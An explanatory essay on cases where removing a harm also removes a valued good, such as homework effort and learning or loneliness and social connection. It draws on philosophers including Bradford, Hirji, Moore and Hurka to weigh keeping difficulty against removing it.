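# When removing a harm would also remove goods people value: how AI systems should decide

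## How a harm and a good can be tied together

Many harms come with something that people value. Practicing an instrument or algebra is tiring and often frustrating, but it is how people learn. Loneliness hurts, but the pain can lead people to seek company. AI systems can now write essays, keep lonely people company and drive cars, so their designers have to decide what a system should do when removing a harm would also remove a good.

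A student has a math problem due in the morning and an AI assistant that can solve it in seconds. Working it out alone would take the evening and might still produce a wrong answer. The student asks for the solution.

A person with few friends talks every night to an AI companion, a chatbot built for conversation and emotional support. The conversations make the evenings less lonely, but they may also make it easier to turn down invitations.

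A woman owns a car that could drive itself and would crash less often than she does, but she loves driving, so she prefers to drive it herself.

The safety gap in the driver's case is real for at least one company's driverless taxis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers over roughly 50 million autonomous miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers. How much safety the driver gives up depends a good deal on where she lives. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco.

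A case is a package deal when no option now available removes the harm and keeps all of the good tied to it. It can stop being one when somebody invents a new option. Plenty of labour-saving technology never raised the problem. *Against frictionless AI* (Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht, 2026) classes the work that washing machines took over as excess friction, tedious effort with little benefit for learning or meaning, and the clothes still come out clean. Whether the student faces a package deal depends on what the assistant can do and on what the student wants. An assistant that can only give the full solution or refuse creates a package deal, but one that can point to the misread sign in line three may not. An engineer who needs the same number for a bridge calculation loses nothing by getting it from a machine. Calling a case a package deal doesn't settle what anyone should do, since the good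 may be slight and the harm severe.

### The kinds of link

With a constitutive link, the good logically includes the harm or difficulty. Zohar and colleagues compare two people at the top of a mountain, one who hiked up and one who took the chairlift. They use the example mainly to show what the hiker gains in learning and motivation along the way, but it also illustrates the logical point. Both people have the view, but only the hiker has climbed the mountain, and no improvement to the chairlift could change that. The philosopher Gwen Bradford's account extends this to achievement in general, which she defines as a result that someone competently brings about by a difficult process.

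Compassion for a friend's pain requires a friend in pain. In *Value Theory*, Hurka counts the compassion as good but argues that it is always worth less than the pain is bad, so a situation with both cannot be better than one with neither. When the link between a harm and a good is constitutive, removing the harm also removes the good, but it doesn't follow that anyone should want to keep both.

A causal link is looser, because the harm helps bring about the good but something else could in principle do so too. For example, spacing out practice, mixing topics, or recalling a fact instead of rereading it may lower performance during a study session but improve retention afterwards. Psychologists who study memory call these desirable difficulties. *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* applies the idea to chatbots. A student who asks ChatGPT to explain a concept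 or propose a solution skips generating and connecting ideas, which would have fixed the material in memory. The fluent text may also leave the student overconfident.

But understanding is separate from the effort that produced it. If a better teacher brought the student to the same understanding in half the time and without the frustration, the understanding would be just as complete. The effort can therefore be removed without losing the good, provided that something else produces it. The amount of effort matters too. Zohar and colleagues cite research in which effort and meaning follow an inverted U, with moderate effort adding meaning and excessive effort overwhelming people, so an assistant that removes some of the difficulty could help where one that removes all of it would not.

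The student's evening involves both kinds of link. Effort is a cause of understanding the method and a part of solving the problem unaided. With a very good tutor, the student could still come to understand the method without that effort, but would not have solved the problem alone.

Loneliness is tied to a good, social connection, because it signals when that good is lacking. *Loneliness Across Phylogeny and a Call for Comparative Studies and Animal Models* (Cacioppo, Cacioppo and colleagues, 2015) compares it with hunger and physical pain, unpleasant states that evolved because they push an animal to act. Hunger follows low blood sugar, pain warns of possible tissue damage, and loneliness arises from a gap between the social relations a person wants and those the person has. This is strictly a causal link, but the feeling is useful only because it tracks a lack, so it matters how the feeling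 ends. Making friends removes both the loneliness and the lack, and nothing good is lost. Someone who loses only the feeling is more like a runner who takes painkillers for a broken ankle and keeps running. Zohar and colleagues fear that AI companions remove only the feeling. Even then, the person could still have social connection if something else prompted them to seek it, such as a sister who calls every Sunday or an AI companion that reminds its user of an invitation.

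How much would be lost depends on how well the signal works, and the evidence on that is mixed. Cacioppo and colleagues acknowledge that chronic loneliness may be maladaptive in modern life. The response they describe also includes self-defence. Prairie voles isolated from their partners explored less and did more to evade predators. *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* reports a field study in which people felt lonelier on days of isolation than on ordinary days but wanted less social contact, though the researchers had predicted they would want more.

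In *This too shall pass?*, Oh (2026) looked for a condition that affects whether lonely people seek company or stay alone. Oh asked 256 American adults to recall a lonely time, had some read that emotions last and others that emotions fade, and offered everyone a choice of two films. Those who read that emotions last leaned towards a film about friends travelling together, while the others leaned towards one about a person travelling alone. Choosing a film is very different from ringing a friend, but it would still be rash to assume that a lonely evening without the chatbot would have ended in company.

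The driver values being free to drive, and she has that freedom only while she can choose the more dangerous of two ways to travel. A law that removed that choice would end the freedom along with the danger. But the freedom depends only on crashes being possible, and she would be just as free if she drove for thirty years without crashing. Better brakes can therefore make crashes rarer without reducing her freedom.

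Unlike the student and the lonely person, she also puts other people at risk. Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue in *When human beings are like drunk robots* that driving by hand should be illegal once driverless vehicles pose a lower risk to third parties than human drivers do.

### Difficulty, risk, pain and deprivation

People often use the word "struggle" for difficulty, risk, pain and deprivation alike, which makes it unclear what an AI system would be removing. Difficulty is the effort a task requires. It need not involve suffering, as when someone is absorbed in a hard crossword. Risk is the chance of a harm. The harm may never happen, and the person at risk may not notice the risk. Pain is a physical or mental experience that feels bad. Deprivation is the lack of something a person needs or wants, whether or not the lack hurts.

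| | Difficulty | Risk | Pain | Deprivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student | working out a method | a wrong answer and a poor mark | frustration, on a bad evening | none, if teaching is available |
| The lonely person | getting along with people who disagree and disappoint | rejection | the ache of loneliness | too few close relationships |
| The driver | steady attention to the road | a crash, for her or for others | none unless she crashes | none while she may still drive |

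Confusion does the most damage in the lonely person's row. *Understanding Loneliness in Younger People* divides loneliness into a core of deprivation, a sense of whether the situation can change, and emotions such as sorrow and shame. A chatbot might relieve the sorrow without reducing the deprivation. Cacioppo and colleagues point out that people can feel lonely within a marriage or a family, and that some people prefer little company and are not lonely, so the deprivation is not simply a matter of being alone.

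*Against frictionless AI* combines several of these in its definition of friction. Zohar and colleagues use the word for the experience of difficulty in pursuing a goal, often along with frustration and corrective feedback. Evidence that effort helps people learn would support keeping the difficulty, but it would not by itself show that the frustration does any good. An assistant might be able to reduce the frustration while leaving the task as hard as before.

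### What counts as a loss

Whether the student has lost anything by getting the answer depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of wellbeing into three families, a now-standard division that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, skipping the problem is no loss in itself, and the student has gained a pleasant evening. The student might lose the satisfaction of solving the problem and whatever enjoyment the skill would have brought in later years, minus the frustration of acquiring it. If the student enjoys the mistaken belief that reading the solution amounted to understanding it, the mistake does the student no harm unless it leads to less pleasure or more pain later.

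Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants, so for them, whether a student has lost anything depends on what that student wanted. A student who wanted the homework done has lost nothing, but one who wanted to solve the problem has had that desire frustrated, however pleasant the evening was. Since people want several things at once, some desire theorists give priority to desires about one's life as a whole. On that version, a wish to become a mathematician can outweigh the wish to be finished tonight. Others consider what a person would want if fully informed, which matters for a student who doesn't know how much next term's course will depend on this one.

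Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for people beyond pleasure and the satisfaction of desire, often including knowledge and friendship. On such a theory, the student can lose something without minding, or even after asking for it. On Hurka's account, knowledge requires a belief that matches the world, and achievement requires making the world match a goal. A student who copies the solution gains a true belief, so the loss of knowledge is partial. But Hurka notes that many writers give most value to knowledge that explains many other things, and a method explains more than a single answer. These writers often also give most value to complex and challenging activities, and copying a solution is neither complex nor challenging.

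A thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick shows how much the theories differ. Imagine a machine that gives a person any experience, such as writing a great novel, without the person ever knowing it is an illusion. A simple hedonist has to count a lifetime on the machine as ideal if it is pleasant enough. A desire theorist can object that people want to write the novel, not just seem to, although, as Hurka observes, this objection doesn't apply to someone who wants to plug in. An objective list theorist can say that the novelist on the machine has achieved nothing, whatever he or she wanted. Under hybrid theories, goods such as knowledge benefit a person only if the person enjoys or wants them.

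Surveys measure something narrower than any of this. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, divides subjective wellbeing into life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia, and recommends measuring all three. Life evaluation is people's considered judgement of their lives, usually given as a rating of life satisfaction. Affect is how people feel at a particular time, and is measured most accurately by asking about a short period such as the past day. Eudaimonia covers whether people find what they do worthwhile and meaningful, and whether they feel competent and free to direct their own lives. The OECD reports that close to 90% of its member countries collect life satisfaction data, but that practice on mood and meaning still differs. The measures could easily give different results for the student, whose mood might be better that night but whose sense of competence might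 be worse by the end of term. A rating of meaning records only whether people find their own lives worthwhile, so it cannot replace an objective list. None of the three measures would show whether the student can do the problem, and the OECD accordingly treats knowledge and skills as a separate part of wellbeing.

People who accept all these distinctions still disagree about what an AI system should do when a harm and a good are tied together. Some would keep the harm because they think the good outweighs it. Others would remove the harm and accept the loss of whatever depended on it. A third group would let the person affected choose, since it is that person's life. A fourth thinks designers should build a new option that removes the harm and keeps the good.

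## The case for keeping difficulty

The case for keeping difficulty can start from a visit the psychologist and philosopher William James made to the Assembly Grounds on Chautauqua Lake in New York State, a summer town devoted to learning and recreation. He describes it in *What Makes a Life Significant*, an address to students that he published in 1899. The town had a college, a chorus of seven hundred voices, daily lectures and every kind of sport, with no poverty, drunkenness, crime or police. James came for a day and stayed for a week, spellbound, but when he left he was astonished to catch himself saying "Ouf! what a relief!"

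James wondered what the town had lacked, and his first answer was struggle. Nobody there was in danger, the good had already won, and he thought people need to see the fight still going on. That answer alone would have been a simple argument against making life too safe. But on the train towards Buffalo he saw a workman high on the edge of a building's iron frame, and realised he had been overlooking the courage that ordinary work demands every day. For a while he agreed with Tolstoy that labouring people led the most significant lives.

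James gave up that view too. Walter Wyckoff, who had worked as an unskilled labourer demolishing buildings at West Point, reported that the men in his gang took no pride in the work and longed for the signal to quit. He called theirs "hard, barren, hopeless lives". James concludes that their lives were like this because most of the men had no ideal that the work served. He rules out dirt, since the polar explorer Nansen got much dirtier, and poverty, since people admire it in a hero. Wyckoff did the same work, but he had set himself to see the job through and to understand the lives of the others, so his effort had a purpose. James thinks ideals without effort are no better, and calls them the cheapest things in life. He decides that a significant life joins some ideal to "some man's or woman's pains".

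On this view, a student who works hard at algebra only to avoid a bad mark is a little like the demolition gang, and one who works hard at it because she hopes to become a mathematician is more like Wyckoff. The assistant would take something from the second student that it wouldn't take from the first.

James was writing as a spectator, though, and he knew it. He says that he is describing the kind of significance that outsiders can recognise. A town can be dull to watch and very good to live in, and he grants that even the people at Chautauqua probably had struggles he couldn't see. His relief at leaving is evidence about what stirs a visiting professor. To show that difficulty is good for the person who faces it takes a further argument. (James returned to the need for strenuous effort in a later essay, "The Moral Equivalent of War".)

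### What makes an achievement valuable

The most developed argument of that kind builds on Gwen Bradford's definition of achievement. In *Achievement*, she defends each part of the definition and then asks what makes achievements good.

An achievement involves a process that ends in a product. The product can be a separate thing, like a novel, or the activity itself, like a performance of a sonata. The product doesn't have to be valuable. Being on top of Everest has no value in itself, but Hillary and Tenzing's climb was a great achievement.

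The process that leads to an achievement must also be difficult. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm, but not for most other people. Bradford holds that difficulty is purely a matter of effort, not complexity. Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, explains this with two of her examples: a chat in one's native language is very complex but easy, whereas holding a heavy rock overhead is simple but hard. Bradford counts only effort above a certain intensity, because otherwise a mild effort that went on for long enough would count as more difficult than an hour of exhausting work.

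Finally, the person must bring about the product competently. Someone who stumbles on a cure for cancer has not achieved it. According to von Kriegstein, Bradford's test is roughly whether the person has enough justified true beliefs about how their actions cause the result. Luck is allowed if the person properly understood what they were doing. Bradford counts the development of penicillin as an achievement, although it involved much luck.

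Bradford explains why achievements are good by appealing to perfectionism, the theory that exercising characteristically human capacities is good in itself. Nearly all perfectionists include reason among these capacities, and Bradford adds the will. An achievement exercises the will because it is difficult and reason because it requires competence. Since it exercises both in a single process, it is what philosophers since G. E. Moore have called an organic unity, a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. The achievement is worth *w* + *r* + *u*, where *w* is the value of exercising the will, *r* is the value of exercising reason, and *u* is the additional value of exercising both together. Someone who held up a rock all morning and did easy logic puzzles all afternoon would get *w* and *r* but not *u*.

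The view is strongest here, because a better product cannot make up for the loss. The assistant's solution may be shorter and more elegant than anything the student would have found, but a student who copies it exercises hardly any will or reason, so *w*, *r* and *u* are all close to zero.

Bradford argues that difficulty adds value to an achievement, using an example of two novelists that Hirji (2018) retells in *Not Always Worth the Effort*. Smith writes his novel with the usual mixture of frustrating and productive days. Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, struggles with his mental health and finds the writing agonising. The two novels are equally good. If an achievement were worth exactly what its product is worth, the two men's achievements would be equally valuable. Bradford thinks Jones has achieved more, and she attributes this to difficulty because, by stipulation, nothing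 else differs.

A critic could reply that Jones produced a display of courage and persistence as well as a novel, and that this display accounts for the difference. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The intrinsic value of achievements* (2017) gives Bradford's answer, which is that the critic still has to explain why the display is valuable, and the most plausible explanation is her own view, that it involves triumph over adversity. The example may still prove less than she wants, because readers feel sorry for Jones and admire his character, so their judgement of his achievement may partly be a judgement of him.

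Bradford also imagines a utopia where people can get everything they need at the touch of a button and can cure boredom with a pill, as Dunkle (2019) reports in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*. She expects people there would still set themselves challenges. (The philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a similar utopia and filled it with games.) Since the challenges would serve no further purpose, people must find something in them worth choosing for its own sake. She sees the same thing in hobbies today, such as when people bake their own bread even though they could easily buy better.

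A hedonist can answer that challenges are fun, and that a pill against boredom would not supply that fun. Even if Bradford is right, the argument supports only difficulty that people would choose. Someone in the utopia might well take up mountaineering or writing novels, but nobody there would choose Jones's year.

The theory also doesn't tell people to make life harder whenever they can. Bradford accepts that washing clothes on a washboard would be an achievement, but people have better things to do, some of which are also achievements. So what the student loses depends partly on how they spend the rest of the evening. If the assistant frees three hours for composing a string quartet, the student may gain more than they lose. Bradford is also willing to count an art heist as an achievement, so an achievement need not be worth pursuing.

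The value of difficulty gives the driver little reason to keep driving. Bradford thinks that learning to drive is an achievement but everyday driving is not, so a woman who wants to keep driving herself would do better to appeal to her freedom. The argument applies better to the lonely person, because Bradford counts building a good relationship as a difficult achievement, and a companion that is always available and never takes offence leaves very little to achieve.

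### Success that comes easily

Bradford's theory implies that a flawless performance of a Paganini caprice is not an achievement for a violin virtuoso who plays it with little effort, though most listeners would call it one. An amateur who struggles through the same piece and makes mistakes might achieve more. Bradford replies that the caprice is difficult for violinists in general, so the performance is an achievement by their standard, though not by the virtuoso's own. She could add that his real achievement was becoming a virtuoso, which took years of hard practice.

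Hirji thinks both replies miss something. If the violinist prepares for months but injures his wrist just before the concert, he has done all the practice yet achieved less than he would have by playing. And a violinist who plays a very difficult piece with ease could reasonably be proud of that ease, because it shows how far he has developed his skill.

An inspired poet is an even harder case for Bradford's view, which locates the value of achievement in the actual exercise of the will. This poet reads for pleasure, hardly practises and writes superb short poems in sudden bursts, without forcing herself to do anything. Bradford can reply that most writers would need enormous effort to produce such poems, but their hypothetical effort does not exercise this poet's will.

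Dunkle uses a comparison to rebut the appeal to training, even in cases where the person did train. Helga and Liam are painters who have learned to work in the same patient, untroubled way. One year Helga paints a picture that starts a new movement, and Liam, working just as methodically, doesn't. If the only achievement were becoming a patient painter, they would have achieved the same amount.

A better defence of Bradford is von Kriegstein's (2017) suggestion, in *Effort and Achievement*, that people who admire effortless success are admiring ability rather than achievement. This is a plausible account of the virtuoso, but it is less convincing about Helga, who works the same way as Liam and has still done something he hasn't.

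Von Kriegstein also argues that effort need not feel like a struggle, because effort is the use of one's own limited mental and physical resources. In one example, Billy and Liz are equally good at mathematics and both score 90% on a fifteen-minute test. Billy loves the subject and starts eagerly, while Liz keeps wanting to think about the novel she is reading and finishes exhausted. Von Kriegstein says that both children used the same amount of their resources on the mathematics, but Liz had the additional task of keeping her mind off the novel. Athletes who are completely absorbed in a race likewise make an enormous effort without having to force themselves.

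So the poet may be working harder than it seems, and perhaps Helga is too. But this defence creates a problem for Bradford, who describes effort as exertion of the will and gives examples such as dragging oneself out of a cosy bed. If people can make great efforts with nothing to overcome, it is less clear that exerting the will is what makes effort valuable.

Dunkle avoids the problem differently, by measuring difficulty by the effort competitors would need. Difficulty is the effort the average competitor would have to make to match the result, minus the effort the average competitor makes in an average task of that kind. The bigger the difference, the greater the achievement. The virtuoso's ease no longer counts against him, because other violinists would have to strain to match him.

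Dunkle's account also explains why needless difficulty usually adds nothing to an achievement. Suppose a writer injects capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, under his skin before starting an essay. Bradford can say that the pain will probably make him write less competently and that he has plenty of other reasons not to do it. But if he writes just as well, she has to say that the pain made the essay a greater achievement. For Dunkle, the pain adds nothing unless most essayists do the same. This exception is less absurd than it sounds, because sport has arbitrary rules that make the task harder for everyone, and those rules are why hitting a double in baseball is an achievement.

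Dunkle drops the requirement of competence, which is harder to defend once AI can do the work. On this account, someone who follows a dowsing rod through a desert and trips over buried treasure has a valuable achievement if the treasure was hard to find. Suppose a student presses a button and receives a proof that would have taken the rest of the class a week. If the student is compared with the class, this counts as a highly valuable achievement. Dunkle could reply that pressing a button and proving a theorem are different activities, and that pressing a button is easy for anyone. But that reply depends on how to sort activities into kinds, which Dunkle leaves for another paper. Bradford's competence condition rules out the student's case because the student has no idea how the proof works.

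Dunkle's account also gives rather little credit to the student who does the work. An ordinary homework problem doesn't take most students much effort, so solving it is not much of an achievement, however long this particular student spent on it. Bradford's theory has the opposite problem. Von Kriegstein objects that it makes Michael Phelps's Olympic gold no more of an achievement for him than swimming a mile within an hour was for a third grader. For an assistant deciding how much help to give one student, Bradford's measure seems better, because what matters there is how much the task demands of that student.

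Hirji also treats achievement as relative to the person but doesn't require difficulty. Hirji defines an achievement as a competently produced result that tests the limit of one of the person's capacities, which include creativity, reason, physical ability and perhaps the will. Testing the limit usually takes effort, which is why so many achievements are difficult, but for a violinist it can mean playing with ease. Hirji admits that the list of capacities is unfinished and that "testing the limit" is vague. Still, this account fits the virtuoso and the poet better than Bradford's does. It also implies that a designer should try to preserve problems that stretch the student's reasoning, and that the student's effort matters mostly as a sign of this stretching.

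### Hardship that nobody chose

If effort adds value, then the death of Jones's wife made his novel a greater achievement. This is alarming because it suggests that someone could defend leaving people poor or ill by saying they will have more to overcome.

Hirji supports this point with a story adapted from Virginia Woolf. William and Judith are siblings in Elizabethan England, equally gifted at poetry. William goes to school and then to London, where he is free to write. Judith's family keep her busy with chores, discourage her from writing and marry her off against her will, and she manages only a few middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If Judith has the harder struggle, Bradford's theory implies that her achievement has more essential value (its value simply as an achievement) than William's. It also implies that her sonnets have more of this value than the great poems she would have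 written if left in peace. Hirji thinks this is backwards, because injustice has robbed Judith of an achievement.

Bradford can reply that William's achievement was greater in one way, because she allows the value of the product to add to an achievement's overall value. She can also say that it was remarkable for Judith to write anything at all, and that people who rank William far above her have not noticed what Judith was up against. In conversation with Hirji, Bradford suggested that intuition is not a reliable guide to which part of an achievement's value is essential. These are fair points about the sonnets Judith wrote, but they do less to explain why it would have been better for her to have an easier life and write the poems she was capable of.

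According to Hirji, the two poets face different kinds of difficulty. William's is intrinsic to writing. He revises obsessively until the poem satisfies him, and that effort develops his talent. Much of Judith's is extrinsic, because she struggles to find an hour to write and to convince herself that she isn't wasting it. Her hardship exercises her will but stops her from exercising her talent. Most of the difficulty of climbing Everest, by contrast, is intrinsic to the climbing.

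Bradford could accept this distinction and still keep much of her theory, because the value of an achievement under hardship doesn't show how valuable the hardship itself is. Von Kriegstein says that walking to the grocery store is more of an achievement for his aunt, who has Parkinson's disease, than it is for him. If a drug cured her, the walk would stop being an achievement, but she could put the same effort into something she cared about more. As in Bradford's answer about the washboard, the cure would remove one use for the will and leave plenty of others.

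Von Kriegstein thinks achievement depends on both the total effort a person makes and the share of the person's resources that the effort takes. The two can differ, just as a gift of $2,500 can be half of one man's wealth while $31 million is one percent of another's. Illness shrinks a person's resources, so the same walk takes a larger share of them and may, by that measure, be a greater achievement. But a healthy person can also give everything they have to a task, and will get further with it.

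Poverty is even harder to defend, since it brings deprivation as well as difficulty. Wyckoff's fellow labourers sold their strength each day because they would otherwise have gone hungry, and their employer could easily replace anyone who collapsed. James didn't think people should be willing to stay in such a life. He quotes at length from the preacher Phillips Brooks, who found dignity in poverty but conceded that praise of it can sound like mockery. James ends by saying that the distribution of wealth will have to change, but that the change will make no "genuine vital difference" to people's lives, because they can combine an ideal with effort under any conditions. That claim could make a comfortable audience complacent. But if it is true, people can still do this after poverty has gone, so nobody needs to preserve poverty for the sake of meaning.

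The theory therefore most supports keeping difficulty that is part of something a person is trying to do. For the student, working out the method is part of solving the problem, but being tired after a late shift at a restaurant is not. An assistant that drafted the student's emails and sorted out next week's shifts would remove the kind of difficulty that kept Judith from her desk. Whether hardship makes people stronger or their lives more meaningful is a question for experiments.

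Homework is a less clear case because the teacher chose it, and the student may not have chosen the course either. Being forced to do something doesn't stop it from being an achievement, since someone forced to run a marathon has still run it. But compulsion weakens the claim that an assistant damages the student's own project by helping them avoid the task.

### The achievement gap

Lee Sedol, who won eighteen world titles at the board game Go, lost 4–1 to DeepMind's AI program AlphaGo in March 2016. He announced his retirement in November 2019 and said that even as the number one player he would no longer be at the top. Danaher and Nyholm (2020) begin *Automation, work and the achievement gap* with his story. They argue that automation opens up "achievement gaps", in which a machine produces a result, possibly a better one than before, but no human has competently brought it about, so it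 is no longer anyone's achievement.

They judge the size of an achievement by the value of what the person produces, how far the person caused it other than by luck, how much effort, time or stress it took, and how voluntary it was. The account draws heavily on Bradford's but doesn't treat effort as essential. They see no reason to think less of a Mozart opera as an achievement if he composed it with less effort than a lesser composer would have needed. Finding an easier way to do something can also be an achievement.

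When a machine takes over a whole job, the worker's contribution ends. Danaher and Nyholm are more interested in people who keep working alongside machines. They suggest that a mechanic who keeps a factory's robots running is like a touring musician's road crew, necessary but not performing. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm may run all day, which takes considerable effort, but has no part in the planning. Engineers who design a car and leave robots to build it fare best, since they keep the creative work. Even designers might lose out with a system like AlphaGo. Its programmers built and supervised it, but it developed strategies that surprised them, and they could hardly claim its winning moves as their own.

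The same scale applies to the student. A student who devises the approach and leaves the arithmetic to the assistant is like the car designers. A student who carries out the assistant's steps without knowing where they lead is like the warehouse worker, and one who pastes in the finished solution has no achievement to measure.

Lee Sedol's own case fits the argument badly, because AlphaGo never played his moves for him. When he beat a human opponent after 2016, the game was as difficult as ever and he won it just as competently, so on Bradford's theory his achievement was undiminished. He had lost his standing as the best player in the world, which plainly mattered to him but is a different good. Similarly, an assistant that could solve the student's problem diminishes the student's achievement only if the student hands the problem over.

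Scholars disagree about how serious the gaps are. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to Danaher and Nyholm, agrees that automation threatens achievement at work but argues that talk of "gaps" rests on conceptual ambiguities. Scripter, in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (2024), separates a weak claim, that automation may make such gaps appear, from a strong one, that it may leave people with fewer chances of achievement on balance. The weak claim is hard to deny, but supporting the strong one requires counting the achievements that automation makes possible as well as those it ends. Danaher and Nyholm give one reason for pessimism, that creative and supervisory work tends to go to an elite few. But they offer no such count, and their examples alone can't show whether the losses outweigh the gains.

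Danaher and Nyholm also consider three responses to the loss of achievement at work. Employers could offer other sources of meaning, such as autonomy and good company, but Danaher and Nyholm suspect these would be little consolation to someone whose job is stapling paper. A furniture factory could let its machines build the tables and have people carve their own designs on them, which would work as long as customers wanted the carving. Workers could also take pride in what the whole team produces, if their own part in it felt essential.

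The remaining option is to seek achievement outside work, in sport, art, family life and hobbies. Danaher and Nyholm warn that machines may open gaps in achievement there too. But a hobbyist who leaves the machine off gives up only a better result. A warehouse worker who ignores the algorithm's route risks a reprimand, and a student who works unaided may get the lowest mark in the class if everyone else hands in flawless machine-made solutions.

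## The case for removing the harm

The best case for removing harms is that some goods exist only as responses to an evil, such as rescue from danger or comfort in grief. People are right to admire these goods, but the goods do not justify keeping the evil. The argument generalises from examples like firefighting. A town without fires would see less bravery from its firefighters, but nobody concludes that it should keep some faulty wiring to preserve that bravery.

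A hedonist would reach the same conclusion more quickly, by denying that bravery has any value beyond the pleasure it brings or the pain it prevents. The argument here doesn't depend on that premise, because someone can want the wiring fixed and still believe that courage and compassion are good in themselves and that a world without them would lack something.

### Mixed goods

The philosopher G. E. Moore made a version of this argument in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He calls something a mixed good if it is good as a whole but has something evil or ugly as an essential part. His main examples are courage and compassion, which both involve awareness of something bad and a negative attitude towards it, as when someone endures their own pain or pities another person's undeserved suffering. To show that the badness matters, Moore imagines a man filled with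 pity because somebody else is happily admiring a thing that deserves admiration. Nobody would think well of that pity. Awareness of evil is therefore part of these goods, and Moore accepts that some admirable things would disappear without it.

Moore points out that people can be aware of an evil that doesn't exist, so that need not be a reason to keep some evil in the world. The audience at *King Lear* feels compassion for Lear, though nobody has to suffer what he suffers. Compassion logically requires the thought of suffering, which a playwright can supply.

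Moore also distinguishes the value a thing has "as a whole" from the value it has "on the whole". The first is the extra value that comes from combining the parts. The second also includes the value of the parts by themselves. Compassion for real pain may have considerable value as a whole, but the pain still counts against it, and Moore thinks that a real evil always makes the total negative. He grants that compassion for real suffering is somewhat better than compassion for imaginary suffering, but not by enough to make up for the suffering. He writes that it "is not a positive good that suffering should exist" just so that people can pity it. His ideal world would include tragedies on the stage but no actual evils.

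Moore directs this conclusion at theodicies, which try to explain why a good God allows evil. He concedes that their reasoning could be valid in principle, because an evil might be logically necessary for the greatest good, but he sees no reason to think that any evil is.

Moore doesn't give much of an argument that the evil always outweighs the good, and mostly relies on readers to agree. Theatre can also replace real evils more easily as an occasion for compassion than as an occasion for courage. A woman in the audience can pity Lear, but she can't be brave on his behalf or endure a pain she doesn't have. A fire drill might call for courage if the crew believed the fire was real, but Moore thinks a mixed good is worse when it depends on a false belief in an evil than when it depends on ordinary fiction. An ideal world would therefore probably have less courage in it, and the case for removing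 a real fire has to rest on the claim that the harm it does outweighs the good of the bravery.

Compassion still has value in the actual world. Moore says that where an evil already exists, it is good for people to pity, hate or endure it. A friend who sits with someone in pain makes the situation better even if the pain doesn't ease. But Moore rules out creating or keeping the pain for the friend's sake.

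### The comparative principle

Moore made this claim about compassion but not about attitudes in general. He thought, for instance, that admiring a beautiful thing is worth more than the beauty. Hurka (2003) argues in *Moore in the Middle* that the claim should cover all attitudes. According to his comparative principle, an attitude to something is always less good or bad than the thing itself. Being glad about a friend's pleasure, for example, is less good than the pleasure.

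Suppose a pain counts as −10. Hurka considers the possibility that an attitude can be worth up to half as much as its object, which would make compassion for this pain worth up to 5.

| | Pain | Compassion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and no compassion | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Pain and compassion | −10 | +5 | −5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the pain counts as −10 and compassion is worth *c*, the total is below zero for any *c* less than 10. Compassion is still better than feeling nothing when someone can't stop the pain, but anyone who can prevent the pain should do so, even though the value of the compassion is lost too.

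A more intense pain makes the situation much worse overall, even though it calls forth more virtue. In Hurka's *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* (2010), an ideally virtuous person is pained five times as much by a pain that is five times as intense. If the value of the compassion grows in proportion, then increasing the pain from −10 to −50 raises the value of the compassion from 5 to 25, and the total falls from −5 to −25.

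Moore's contemporary Hastings Rashdall held the reverse, that an attitude always has more value than its object. If a pain worth −10 prompted compassion worth +12, the total would be +2, and a world with both would be better than a world with neither. Few people would accept that a friend's toothache, together with compassion for it, makes the world better. Hurka makes the same point about shame. It is good for a man to be ashamed of a vicious impulse, but it would have been better if he hadn't had the impulse.

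Not everyone agrees that virtue can go into a sum like this. *Virtue is a Great Moral Good* defends, against Hurka, the Aristotelian view that the value of virtue differs from the value of a state of affairs and is in some sense greater. If that is right, the 5 in the table is misleading. But a critic who rejects the sum can't use it to show that the compassion makes up for the pain, and would need some other reason for leaving the pain in place.

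### One pain and many sympathisers

The comparative principle compares one attitude with one object, but many people can feel compassion for the same pain. If the pain has a value of −10 and each person's compassion has a value of +5, two compassionate friends bring the total to zero and three bring it to +5. If a million television viewers felt compassion for a man trapped under a fallen crane, adding the values this way would wrongly make his accident one of the best things to happen that year.

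The sum leaves out the pain of compassion. Hiller (2012), in *The Unusual Logic of Hurka's Recursive Account*, explains that Hurka counts sympathetic pain as both good, because it is a fitting response to an evil, and evil, because it is a pain. Hurka points out that people sometimes hide their hurts from friends to spare them pain. If sympathetic pain were simply good, people would have a reason to tell everyone they knew about their hurts.

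This helps only if the pain of compassion is bad enough. If each friend's compassion is worth 5 as a response and −6 as a pain, every additional friend makes the total worse. If the pain counts for only −2, each friend still adds 3, and four friends are enough to make the total positive. Hiller suggests a simpler account, on which all pain is evil and sympathetic pain isn't good. It only seems good because it tends to accompany good things, such as wishing someone well or helping. But if wishing someone well is good, a million viewers who wish the trapped man well raise the same problem.

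Another option is to apply the principle to everyone's combined compassion. The first friend's could count for 5, the second's for 2.5, the third's for 1.25 and so on, so the sum would never reach 10. This gives the right answer, but it is hard to explain why the tenth friend's compassion should be worth almost nothing when it is as sincere as the first's.

Moore's theatre would preserve most of the good without the accident, but not all of it. A million people could watch *King Lear* instead, but Moore thinks that compassion for real suffering is slightly better than compassion for Lear's. If the difference is 0.1 per person, the total difference exceeds 10 once the audience reaches 101 people.

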